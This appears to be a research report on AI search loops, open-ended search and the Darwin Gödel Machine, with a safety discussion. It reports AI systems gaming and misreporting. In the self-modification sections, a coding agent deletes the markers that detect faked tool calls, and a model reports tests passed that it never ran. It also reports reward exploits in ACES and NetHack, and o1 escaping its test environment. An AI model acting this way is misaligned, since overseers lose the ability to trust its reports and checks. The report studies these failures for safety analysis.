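The agents failed despite having enough money and criticism. Both spent less than half of the $3,000. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. An evaluator that correctly rejects a candidate helps little if the model can't think of a better one.

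Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. But when the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, nearly all of the same failures appeared.

### Whether the gap is growing

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all worked on that study, argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

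There is good evidence for the first. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had fairly clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give.

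*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to write. The agents fell well short, though they were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, this measure would also penalise a good idea that nobody else had.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly did not choose better questions. No program can check the design of such a study, so models can do well on some parts of open-ended research even without an automatic evaluator.

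All these results come from a single period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. For that, someone has to give older and newer models the same tasks with and without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn did this on four of their tasks, hiding the scoring method and the validation data from two Claude models:

| | Multiplier with a visible score | Multiplier with a hidden score |
|---|---|---|
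| Claude Opus 4.5 (older) | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 (newer) | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Removing the score roughly halved both models' multipliers. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with a visible score and about nine times without it, so the proportional gap changed little. With only four tasks, the uncertainty is large, and neither drop is statistically significant.

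This is evidence against a growing gap, but only for open-ended tasks with a definite goal. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to stand in for the hidden score. Opus 5.0 often chose public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had to decide what would count as a good answer, and nobody has yet compared several generations of models on that.

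## Search for novelty and interest in place of a fixed goal

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up promising research directions because small early tests went badly. A loop that keeps only its best-scoring candidates can likewise discard ones that would have led to a good result. *Open-ended search* is meant to avoid this by rewarding candidates for being new or interesting, whether or not they come closer to a goal.

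### The deceptive maze

The standard example is a maze devised by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on evolutionary search before language models. Their search produces small neural networks that steer a simulated robot. With an ordinary objective, each network's score depends on how close to the goal its robot stops. One dead end lies beside the goal, behind a wall, so robots that drive into it score well. Robots that start along the correct route first move away from the goal, so they score badly and the search drops them. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley call this *deception* and argue that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it.

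Their alternative, *novelty search*, uses the goal only to decide when to stop. It scores a candidate $x$ by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours so far. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops in the crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest predecessors, scores 2. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, 20, 25 and 30 units from the nearest, scores 25, even if it is further from the goal. As more robots stop in that corridor, it loses its novelty and the search moves on.

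In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a hard maze in 93 of 100 runs. Objective search did far worse on that maze and never solved two harder ones. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that objective search took about twice as long as novelty search on a medium map and failed in all 50 runs on a harder one. But on one difficult map, novelty search succeeded in only 14 runs.

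Novelty search suits a maze because a run can end in only a few different places. Describing behaviour by two traits with ten levels each gives 100 kinds of behaviour, but ten such traits give ten billion. Most of those are probably useless, so somebody has to choose traits that matter.

Changing the objective may also be enough. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides the maze into regions and treats the reward earned in each as a separate objective. The search considers these objectives in random order, so a candidate that excels in one region can survive even if its total reward is low. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method beat MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve's database uses to keep its programs varied. The difficulty in such mazes may therefore come from adding the rewards into one score. However, splitting the score also preserves different kinds of candidates, which is much of what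 novelty search does.

### The best candidate of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines variety with quality. The user chooses a few traits and divides their ranges into cells, like the squares of a map. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
2. Alter it.
3. Measure the new candidate's score and its traits.
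4. Store it in the cell for those traits if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

The search sorts candidates into cells by kind, and each competes only with others in its cell, so a mediocre one can survive and later lead to something better in another cell. One such search looked for ways for a six-legged robot to walk and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. It even found a way to walk without using the feet, in which the robot moved upside down.

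### New, learnable and worth learning

A reward for novelty alone can favor worthless things. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red by earning a reward for every screen that differed enough from stored earlier screens. The reward got the agent out of the first room, but the agent then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Its developer had to raise the threshold for how different a screen must be to earn the reward.

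Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, rule out such cases by requiring a system's products to be both novel and learnable for some observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product at time $T$ after studying all products up to time $t$. The products are novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

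$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come. The products are learnable if studying more of them helps, so that for $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later static is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the other condition because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

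A task can meet both conditions and still be pointless. For example, an agent that can collect three pieces of wood in a game can soon learn to collect four, then five. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to pick out the interesting tasks among those the agent is ready to learn. The reasoning is that a model trained on so much human writing has absorbed what people find interesting. Agents trained this way did better than those given tasks at random or according to learning progress alone.

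OMNI needs a supply of possible tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as code, including the simulated environment and the reward. After the agent masters an obstacle course, for example, the model can write a harder or quite different one. Unlike the code-evolution systems described earlier, which keep the search space people gave them, OMNI-EPIC can extend its search space within the limits of its simulator.

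### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied open-ended search to the scaffold itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes the change and tests the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent that uses a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program is more likely to pick parents with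 high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, up from 20% for the starting agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The table shows the results of changing parts of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
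|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, a bad change carries over into every later version, and the search made almost no progress. The winning agent's ancestry shows the value of keeping weaker agents. It includes two versions that scored below their parents, which a search that always built on the best agent would have passed over. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found no search design that reliably beat editing the best program. The DGM result may be specific to this task. It may also be partly luck, because a SWE-bench run took about two weeks and the comparison rests on few runs.

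Some of the gain on the 50 Polyglot search tasks came from selection. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, where its improvement was nearly a third smaller.

The underlying model never changed, so a test of the starting agent would have badly underestimated what the model could do. But the starting agent was deliberately crude, and the loop improved it with familiar ideas from agent design. It gave the agent tools to edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and had it make several attempts and choose the best. The resulting agent was about as good as the best openly available human-built agent, but worse than the best closed ones.

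The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there only from 35.6% to 36.8%, probably because its changes mainly made up for o3-mini's difficulties with the original scaffold. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as limited by its model's capabilities.

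### A perfect score without a repair

The same team tried to make DGM fix a fault. With very long prompts, Claude sometimes wrote out a fake command and a fake result. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code inserted markers into the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a call. The evaluator gave each agent up to 2 points for using its tools and avoiding such imitations.

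Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress, for example by deleting fake results from the output, and reached 1.67. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and exploits were more common when these functions were visible. But the agents could edit the code that produced the markers, so hiding the rest of the evaluator was not enough to prevent exploits.

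### Rewriting the part that makes improvements

Several systems have since extended this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with its descendants, so the search can still give more attention to a low-scoring agent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while working on a task.

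DGM relies on a coincidence: writing a better coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at changing itself. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not. DGM also has a fixed, hand-written step that tells each agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the part that plans and makes changes editable too. They tested this on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores of five runs on new tasks:

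| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant, but the loop reached that level without hand adaptation. The zero scores on paper decisions exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain comes from learning the format.

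The loop also produced general methods of improvement, such as keeping a record of scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. When the team moved the evolved improver to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, it raised the score from 0 to about 0.62 in 50 rounds, while the original improver usually left it at 0. The advantage was mostly in speed, since after 200 rounds, runs with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

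Zhang and colleagues do not claim that improvement accelerates without limit. The language model, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, and the main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing parents. DGM and Hyperagents therefore explore in an open-ended way, but they still measure improvement against a fixed benchmark.

### Judges of interest

A search without a benchmark relies on a judge of what is interesting, which it can exploit like any other evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that fills a MAP-Elites archive with programming puzzles, with one cell for each combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another decided which skills each needed. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model added comments claiming that simple scripts required advanced skills, and the second repeated the claims. The archive filled with what looked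 like a great variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

A good judge of interest can also make a search better at finding flaws in other parts of the evaluation. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) rewarded an agent for what a language model rated as progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It passed the test for success 40% of the time without leaving the first level, by eating a mould that causes hallucinations. These make monsters look like other characters, and the test accepted a monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this trick, perhaps because they explored less well.

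Even an honest model judge has learned what counts as interesting from human writing, so it should recognise variations on familiar ideas more easily than a stepping stone whose value nobody has yet seen. Its judgments are also harder to check than a proof, since the worth of a discovery may become clear only years later. A model that judges its own ideas may also repeat its errors, as it does when it judges its own answers.

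Even an exact evaluator may measure only part of a discovery's value. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designs quantum optics experiments and adds useful designs to its stock of parts. It found a state with ten entangled dimensions where he had expected at most nine. A simulator could confirm the number, but people had to work out how the design achieved it. Months later they found that the design revealed a link between quantum optics and graph theory, which has since led to further discoveries.

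Even a very large set of tasks can also stop producing new behavior. Hughes and colleagues mention AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its abilities stopped surprising observers after about a month, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was too small.

### The safety debate

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces the safety problem to the indirect link between what the designer wants and what the search rewards. The reward in ordinary training is usually a direct translation of the goal, but in open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. The agents that emerge may therefore pursue aims of their own. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

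Ecoffet and colleagues see benefits as well as risks in this divergence. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because they do more than maximise their number of offspring. Tight control could suppress the creativity that makes the search worthwhile. They compare a society where scientists study and publish whatever they like with one where a central agency directs all research. The free society may spread knowledge of dangerous weapons, while the controlled one may discover very little. They leave open how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

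Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI has to be open-ended, because a system that learns only from a fixed dataset will eventually run out of new things to learn. They also expect open-ended discovery to help people manage the risks, much as societies develop new institutions. For safety, they want the search guided towards knowledge that people can understand. But they acknowledge that a superhuman system could keep learning from its own discoveries after people could no longer follow them. The system would then no longer be open-ended for a human observer under their definition.

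Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that if a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, passing a safety test today is little evidence that what it produces later will be safe. They also argue that novelty, speed and safety form a trilemma in which improving any two worsens the third.

The point about testing is strong, and the DGM agent that removed its markers shows how quickly a loop can undermine a check. The rest of the argument is weaker. Unpredictable results need not be harmful. Nobody could have predicted FunSearch's cap sets, which endangered no one. Sheth and colleagues assert the trilemma without proving or measuring it. Their real-world examples, such as an agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first, come from ordinary long-running agents, which they regard as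 forerunners of open-ended ones.

Sheth and colleagues also answer several objections. Some researchers expect groups of agents to learn to cooperate without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less constrained setting. Others point out that open-ended search can improve safety by finding weaknesses in models, which is how Samvelyan and colleagues used it. Sheth and colleagues agree but say the risks still need study. They also respond to those who fear that safety rules will be useless or slow valuable work, arguing that early research can prevent both harmful failures and hasty regulation.

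Both sides could accept limits on what a system can do while it explores. The DGM and Hyperagents teams ran all generated code in isolated environments with time limits, and the DGM team found no harmful behaviour. The Hyperagents team warns that such safeguards may become inadequate as these systems grow more capable, because agents could change faster than people can review them. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much a system's products can change from one to the next, so that reviewers can keep up. That would slow the search, though they do not estimate by how much.

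## The goal and the agency of a search loop

To judge the risks of a search loop, people need to know what goal it serves and whether it can act on the world. The goal is easier to identify in a loop than in most AI systems.

### A goal in a few lines of code

In AlphaEvolve, the goal is the evaluation function, which is ordinary code that a person supplies and can read or replace. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve cannot change this function.

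Suppose an ambulance service wants to place one station on a straight road with villages at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20. A loop proposes positions, and this evaluator scores them:

```
def score(station, villages):
    return -sum(abs(station - v) for v in villages) / len(villages)
```

The score is the average distance to the villages with a minus sign in front, so shorter distances score higher. The best position is kilometre 2. The average distance is then 4.4 km, but the last village is 18 km away. Someone who finds that unacceptable can replace the second line:

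```
    return -max(abs(station - v) for v in villages)
```

This version counts only the distance to the farthest village. The loop now moves the station to kilometre 10, where no village is more than 10 km away and the average distance is 8.8 km. The language model and the scaffold are the same in both runs.

The prompt also describes the task, and its goal may differ from the evaluator's. If the prompt still asks for the shortest average distance, the model will mostly propose positions near kilometre 2. But the loop keeps the proposals with the shortest worst distance and builds on them, so the search should move towards kilometre 10 as long as the proposals vary enough. The wrong prompt slows the search but doesn't change which position scores best.

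### Goals learned in training

A developer could instead train a neural network to choose the position. Training also uses a reward that a person can read, but only to adjust the weights. Once training ends, the network chooses positions without the reward, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights what goal the network has learned. Changing the goal usually requires more training.

The learned goal can also differ from the reward. Suppose the middle village was also the largest on every road in the training data. A network that always picked the largest village would earn the full reward for short average distances, and it would pass any test on similar roads. But on a road whose largest village is at one end, it would put the station there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguishes it from *goal misspecification*, where the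 stated goal fails to capture what people want.

An evaluator cannot misgeneralize in this way, because the same code scores every candidate. But it is easy to misspecify, and most of the exploits described earlier come from misspecified evaluators.

A program that the loop produces can still misgeneralize. If the loop evolves a program to choose positions on many roads, that program later runs without the evaluator, much as a trained network runs without its reward. It could then follow the same faulty rule about the largest village. People can at least try to read the program, though a program of a thousand lines is much harder to understand than a short one. Anyone who understands the short formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's scheduler can work out which machines it favours.

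### What a reader can miss

Readers can see in the evaluator's code what earns a high score, but they have to notice for themselves what the code leaves out. The code in the ambulance example, for instance, does not account for a river between kilometres 3 and 20 whose only bridge floods every winter. The evaluator that accepted a schedule with 297 of its 300 transactions missing also lacked a check it needed.

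Code can also behave differently from how it reads. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study found that the system had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. In Python, measuring a list runs code defined by the list's type, so a candidate that defines its own type of list can set its length to any number. The ambulance evaluator has a similar weakness. It subtracts each village's position from the station's, and a candidate could return a "position" for which every subtraction gives zero. The average distance would then be zero, a perfect score, although nothing in the two lines looks wrong.

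If a trained model acts as the judge, the code reveals even less about the loop's goal. It may be a single line that sends each candidate to the judge and returns the grade. The judge's criteria depend on its weights and are as hard to read as any other learned goal, as with the reward model that began to score safe answers as unsafe. A loop's goal is therefore readable mainly on tasks where an ordinary program can check the outcome.

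The evaluator also doesn't measure the tendencies of the model that writes the candidates. When many candidates would score equally well, those tendencies determine which of them appear. Suppose that each edit to a program has a 1% chance of adding a security hole that the evaluator doesn't check for. If every candidate is a single edit to the same starting program, the winner has a 1% chance of containing a hole. In an evolutionary search, the winner may be the result of 100 successive edits, which raises the chance to 63% if later edits never remove a hole. These tendencies matter a great deal for code that runs in a data centre, but hardly at all for a cap set, which anyone can check.

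In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI systems that help design their successors could deliberately plant backdoors in the code. He believes that current models pick up implicit goals in training, from imitating people and from reinforcement learning. If he is right, a search loop contains goals besides the one in its evaluator, and reading the evaluator's code would not reveal them.

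### How mathematicians worked out what they wanted

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, followed 11 university mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on problems they chose. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 per person. The researchers interviewed them and studied their messages, evaluators and results.

The mathematicians rarely started with a finished goal. Most typed a short description of the problem, and an AI assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluator. They then ran quick tests and used the results to correct the draft. One participant did a series of short runs, changing the setup each time, before starting any that lasted several days. The study calls this process "intentmaking" because people discovered what they wanted partly by seeing the results an evaluator led to.

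In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. A score that only counted slices did not guide the search. The mathematician asked about partial credit but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions but heavily penalizing each missed edge.

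The size of the penalty can determine which solution scores better. Suppose the score is the number of slices plus the penalty, and lower is better. If the penalty for a missed edge is 0.5, five slices that miss one edge score 5.5 and beat a complete solution with six, but if the penalty is 2, they score 7 and lose. Neither value has any mathematical meaning. The penalty is there to guide the search, so even a careful reader of the evaluator could be unsure which parts express the goal and which only help the search find it.

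Exploits were frequent, though the study gives no count. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". People judged progress mainly from the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

These findings qualify the idea that a person writes the goal, because an assistant often drafted it. Some participants rarely write code, and one had not known that they could edit the code by hand. Another reported that asking the assistant to change one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluator. Users could always inspect the evaluator, but some probably relied more on test runs than on reading it.

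The study covers only mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check, and the participants had no strict limits on computing. People with a small computing budget could not revise their goals 200 times, and in a field such as medicine they might not recognise an exploit.

### Selection and control

A loop can have a clear goal without being an agent in the usual sense. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. In *selection*, a process can try any candidate and get feedback on each one, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes which turns are possible next.

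Many systems combine search and control. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller. The search can only be as good as the program's model of its surroundings, while the program's success depends on what happens when it acts.

The loops in earlier sections combine selection and control in different ways:

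| Loop | What the search chooses | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | A program that builds a set of points | People check and study the set |
| AlphaEvolve on Google's scheduler | A rule for ranking machines | The rule runs in data centres without further search |
| WebDreamer | The next click on a website | The system clicks, observes the new page and searches again |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent | The agent carries out software tasks |

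FunSearch works almost entirely by selection, and a bad candidate wastes a little computing time. WebDreamer uses selection inside a controller because it cannot undo an order it has placed. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects among agents, so calling its results mere artefacts would be misleading.

Selection is safe only if the trials do no harm. Google scored scheduling rules in a simulator. If it had scored them on live machines, every trial would have affected a real system, and a bad rule could have disrupted real jobs. Even tests meant to stay inside the search can have effects outside it. During the work on Gemini's probes, some of AlphaEvolve's jailbreak prompts were so long that they crashed servers.

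Selection also becomes more like control when each evaluation takes more resources. Demski notes that choosing what to test next is a control problem, because each test uses up resources that the search can't get back. If a test took infinite resources, the system would have to produce one answer without testing it. FunSearch could test two million programs, so a poor choice of what to try hardly mattered. A machine-learning search that is limited to 200 training runs has to plan them, as an agent would, although it may affect nothing except its own experiments.

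Demski is unsure where the boundary between selection and control lies, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. That seems right for search loops. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule can be analysed as selection, because the loop chose it from many candidates, and also as control, because it has only one chance to work well on next week's jobs, which nobody can include in the test data.

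### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that people slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, speeding up the rest can at most double the task's speed, so the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains from removing the person. Users also prefer a system that produces the result they want to one that only advises them how to get it.

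This pressure is weak in some search loops. Suppose a mathematician spends 4 hours setting up a problem and AlphaEvolve runs for 48 hours. Removing the mathematician would speed up the work by about 8%, but the search would lose someone who notices exploits. If faster chips cut the run to 4 hours, removing the mathematician would double the speed. So the pressure grows as the search improves, as Gwern predicts.

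The argument about intelligence is that an AI system can learn and reason better if it chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. Recordings of thousands of random movements would probably include no successful grip, so a system that only studies those recordings has no success to learn from. A system that can try its best movement, observe the result and improve on it will eventually succeed. On this view, a tool gives its best guess from a fixed set of data and cannot improve itself by acting and collecting new data.

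The case for adaptive search is strong. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did worse without evolution, because the loop could no longer focus on what had worked. NVIDIA's AVO goes further by using an agent to generate candidates, which is the kind of development Gwern expected.

But these choices affect only the search. A model that only writes text and an ordinary program that scores the results found cap sets that neither could have found alone. In that sense, a tool exceeded its unaided competence by using new information from the evaluator, and it didn't need the power to act on the world. Gwern's argument is much stronger where no program can supply that information and the system has to get it from real experiments.

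Greater freedom can also lead to invalid results. The circle-packing programs that scored above 10 billion came from agents that could read source files and run the evaluation themselves. An owner who cares about valid results therefore has some reason to keep the generating step simple.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, and the most effective plan may be to let it act. A loop can find this plan only if its search space includes it, which is possible when searching over business plans or agent designs but not over priority functions for cap sets. An evaluator that scored only expected results would favour the plan.

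Developers may not wait for such a recommendation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies make their models act like agents because users want them to, and that models become more driven as training makes them more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A loop built today is likely to use a model that practised getting around obstacles during training, even if the scaffold only prompts it to write a program.

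### Agents made of readable steps

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took a more favourable view of scaffolds in 2023, arguing that agents built from many calls to a language model are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Each call does a task that people can understand, and the calls exchange ordinary text, so a person can see what the whole system is doing and step in. Such an agent takes a step because the model expects that people would approve of it. If a scaffold adds ability, developers can reach the same level of ability with weaker models, which Christiano thought less likely to deceive their overseers.

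He also feared that if companies spent billions on models and little on agent scaffolds, a small later investment in scaffolds could suddenly make existing models much more capable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a better scaffold greatly raised scores with no change to the model.

Search loops have some of the advantages that Christiano described. The scaffold can store every prompt, candidate and score. FunSearch's researchers found a symmetry by reading a program, and the team working on memory rules used the records to recover a good rule that the search had discarded. FunSearch also beat an earlier bound while using StarCoder, a fairly weak model.

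Unlike Christiano's agents, however, a search loop keeps a step because the result scored well, whether or not a person would have approved of the step. Christiano expected agents to become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, and one of his reasons was that nobody had to give them a measurable goal. A search loop needs one. Exploits are common in loops that still fall well short of human researchers on open-ended work, so his optimism does not apply to search loops.

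A record can also be readable but too long for anyone to read in full. An AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, and the mathematicians in the interview study looked closely at very few. A second model can summarise or inspect the rest, but then people depend on that model's judgement.

Critics of Christiano's view doubted that developers would keep to readable steps. They expected companies to train models end to end on long, complicated tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model. In practice, developers do both, and NVIDIA's smaller olympiad model gained about as much from training as from search. Only the search leaves a record of each attempt that people can inspect, since the effects of training are stored in the model's weights.

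### An honest predictor as a component

Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to remove hidden goals from the model itself. Its core is a "predictor" that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours that the training data labels most text as something somebody said, and only a much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems, as fact. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor should find the best explanation for why they wrote it, which need not be that the Earth is flat. A user can then ask what is true instead of what a person would probably answer.

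*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero and other institutions, argues formally that such a predictor can forecast agents' actions without being an agent itself. It argues that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. It adds that its guarantees concern goals arising within the predictor and don't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent.

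Bengio now proposes to turn a predictor into an agent. Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents. Bengio's solution is to have the predictor estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to build a policy from those estimates. He had earlier treated this kind of conversion mainly as a route to misuse. He now says that his presentations overemphasized that the system was not an agent.

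In this report's terms, the proposed agent contains a search loop in which possible actions are the candidates and the predictor is the evaluator. The goal appears in the question, where people can read and change it. Plain language is less exact than code, but Bengio expects that when a description of harm has several meanings, the predictor will be less certain and the system will probably reject the action.

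A loop of this kind can go wrong even if the predictor is perfectly honest, because a larger search is more likely to encounter a false positive. If one proposed action in 10,000 is both harmful and wrongly approved, an agent that considers 10 actions has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such an action, while an agent that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance. If harmful shortcuts also serve the user's goal better than safe methods do, the agent will tend to choose the wrongly approved action.

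Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained policy could find actions that the safety check wrongly approves, as happens with jailbreaks, and that nobody will build a perfect check. He proposes two defences. First, the predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject actions when that reliability was low. Second, the policy and the safety check would be parts of one network, trained together so that the policy did not learn to exploit areas where the check was uncertain.

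These defences should help with errors where the predictor's confidence is low. They would do less about a confident error, such as the simulated shops that all charged the listed price. Bengio says that similar mathematics can also cover the agent, so that its chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal is extremely small. That claim goes further than the guarantees in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which cover only the predictor. It also concerns harm that the AI would cause of its own accord, not harm that results when a person gives the agent a harmful goal.

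### When a prediction becomes a move

Some critics think the line between predictors and agents is less sharp than Bengio drew it. In a comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D describes an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the move it rates highest, without any change to the model. Raymond D also argues that several models of the world could fit the same data and give different, equally consistent answers, so a very capable predictor could choose among them without anyone noticing.

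The point about chess also holds for Go. AlphaGo Zero's network is a strong player even without search, if a program always picks the move to which the network assigns the highest probability.

How well the player plays, though, depends on what the classifier was trained to predict. Gwern recounts that the original AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of human players, and that playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level. At both stages, treating its predictions as moves was enough to make it a player, but it became superhuman by training on who won the game.

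A reply to Raymond D on the same page uses this difference to defend Bengio's approach. It argues that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes are far in the future, if the system gets rapid feedback from the world, and if much of the world lies between its outputs and the outcome. The most dangerous case would be a system that traded all day for years and learned from a company's share price, and the least dangerous would be a model rewarded directly for its answers, not for their effects.

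The reply is about training, but the same questions help with search loops, which can select for outcomes without changing any weights. FunSearch selects for an outcome, the size of a set of points, but the result is available within seconds and doesn't depend on the program's effects on the world. A loop that wrote messages to customers and kept those that brought in the most money over a year would select for their effects on people. Both loops could use the same language model. A safety test of that model alone could miss the danger in the second loop, because the loop's goal would be in the evaluator and its power to act would come from the scaffold.
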